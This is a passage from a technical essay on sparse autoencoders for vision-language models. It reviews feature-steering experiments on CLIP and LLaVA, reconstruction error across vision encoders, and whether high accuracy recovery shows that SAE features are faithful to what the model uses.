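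The design is strong because the feature's description predicts a specific result that might not have occurred. PatchSAE's feature-removal tests covered many more pictures but measured only whether accuracy fell. However, the evidence from Stevens and colleagues is mostly examples found through manual exploration, without a success rate or a comparison with equally large edits along other directions. They also trained new linear classifiers for both tasks, so the edits don't show how CLIP's own zero-shot classifier would respond.

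Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, edited CLIP's features and observed the effect on LLaVA-1.5. They placed an SAE after layer 22 of the vision transformer, set one feature to a fixed value on every image token, and passed the decoded tokens to the connector. They did not add the reconstruction error back, so the language model's image input came only from the SAE's output. In one test, they gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a pencil feature, LLaVA began to mention a pencil's attributes and eventually wrote only about pencils. In another, setting a knife feature to negative values made LLaVA first describe the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then omit them, though it still mentioned the board and the strawberries.

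They also measured the effect across many features. They asked LLaVA to name the image's content in one word, then used CLIP to measure the similarity between that word and the 16 images that most activated the edited feature. For comparison, the average similarity between an image and its correct class name was 0.283, versus 0.185 for a random class name.

| Input | Features edited | Before the edit | After the edit | Increase as a share of the reference range |
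|---|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 | 48% |
| 1,000 ImageNet pictures | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 | 53% |

Pach and colleagues report the improvement as about 22% of the range between the references, but 22% is the relative increase from 0.212 to 0.259. As a share of the range, the improvement is more than twice as large.

This is good evidence that the language model responds to these directions in a way that fits their meaning, but weaker evidence that LLaVA normally relies on them. The researchers set each feature to 100 on all tokens, which may be far outside its usual range, and real pictures should practically never produce the negative values they used to suppress objects. A closer test of normal use would set a feature to zero only where a picture activates it. These features also come from the vision transformer, so the experiment does not show whether the features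 that Chen and colleagues found inside LLaVA-Gemma's language model affect its answers.

In another example from Pach and colleagues, LLaVA had to identify a rock and explain its answer. In one response, it called the rock a crystal because it looked colourful and shiny. In another, it called the rock coal and mentioned a hole in the centre. Edits may change the reason a model gives as well as its answer, although the stated reason does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer.

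### What the autoencoder leaves out

An SAE can fail to reconstruct a substantial part of the activation. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) measured this error for SAEs with about 30 active features on 12 vision encoders. The unexplained share of variance ranged from 3.0% for the base-size SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP, to 21.5% for the base-size DeiT3, which was trained to classify images. It was 11.5% for the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14 used in LLaVA-1.5. For every encoder, the error was smaller on tokens with unusually large activations, so these totals may understate the error on ordinary tokens.

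The missing part may be mostly noise, as the reconstructions that raised CLIP's accuracy suggest, but it may also contain directions that the model uses on a few pictures. If a direction has strength $s$ on a share $p$ of pictures and is absent otherwise, its contribution to the total variance is

$$p(1-p)\,s^2$$

If the total variance is 10, a direction that appears in one picture in 1,000 with a strength of 3 contributes only 0.09% of the variance. An SAE that leaves 11.5% unexplained could omit more than 100 such directions, even though each is large in the pictures that contain it. Training only weakly favors learning a feature for any of them.

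If one picture in 200 depends on directions that the sparse features miss, and the model gets all of those pictures wrong after substitution, average accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. That is about the standard error for a test set of 5,000 pictures. But those could be the pictures that matter most in a wildlife survey looking for one endangered species.

An SAE can also miss information that the model uses often. Makelov and colleagues found a part of GPT-2 that represented the names of both the giver and the recipient of a book. Deleting either name from it had a similar effect on the model's output. Their SAEs found clear features for many recipients' names but few for givers' names, whose directions were slightly smaller. When the researchers shrank the recipients' directions, the SAEs found more features for the givers. So the size of a direction affected whether an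 SAE found it. GPT-2 is a language model, but SAEs for vision models minimise the same kind of error and could have the same problem.

### How much weight should high recovery carry?

Some researchers treat high recovery under substitution as good evidence. Chatzoudis and colleagues argue that transcoders accurate enough to replace the original MLPs can serve as a reliable proxy for analysing the model. One reason to accept this view is that the model's later layers are fixed, so they can't adapt to a poor reconstruction. If a few features per token keep both the accuracy and the individual answers, they probably preserve most of what the model needs on the pictures tested.

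Makelov and colleagues' tests support the more cautious view that high recovery is necessary but is weak evidence about the features themselves. Different dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction, an average can hide rare failures, and the part the reconstruction leaves out may be enough to do the task alone. This view seems right about individual features, but substitution is stronger evidence about the reconstruction as a whole, provided that agreement is also high. On either view, the LLaVA-Gemma probe is weak evidence of faithfulness because its classifier was new.

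Several observations would help decide between the two views for a particular SAE:

| Observation | If the features capture what the model uses | If high recovery is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on pictures the original model gets wrong | The same mistakes, more often than an unrelated model of equal accuracy makes them | No more shared mistakes than with the unrelated model |
| Performance on the unexplained part alone | Close to the floor | Well above the floor |
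| Edits of single features within their normal range | The change that the description predicted, on most pictures | No change, or unrelated changes |
| Accuracy on rare classes and unusual pictures | Roughly the same loss as on average | A much larger loss |
| A second SAE trained from a different random start | Similar features | Equal recovery with different features |

Comparing mistakes takes the least work, since it needs only the predictions that researchers already produce to calculate accuracy. The edits take more, but they are the only test in the table that checks whether a feature affects the model as described.
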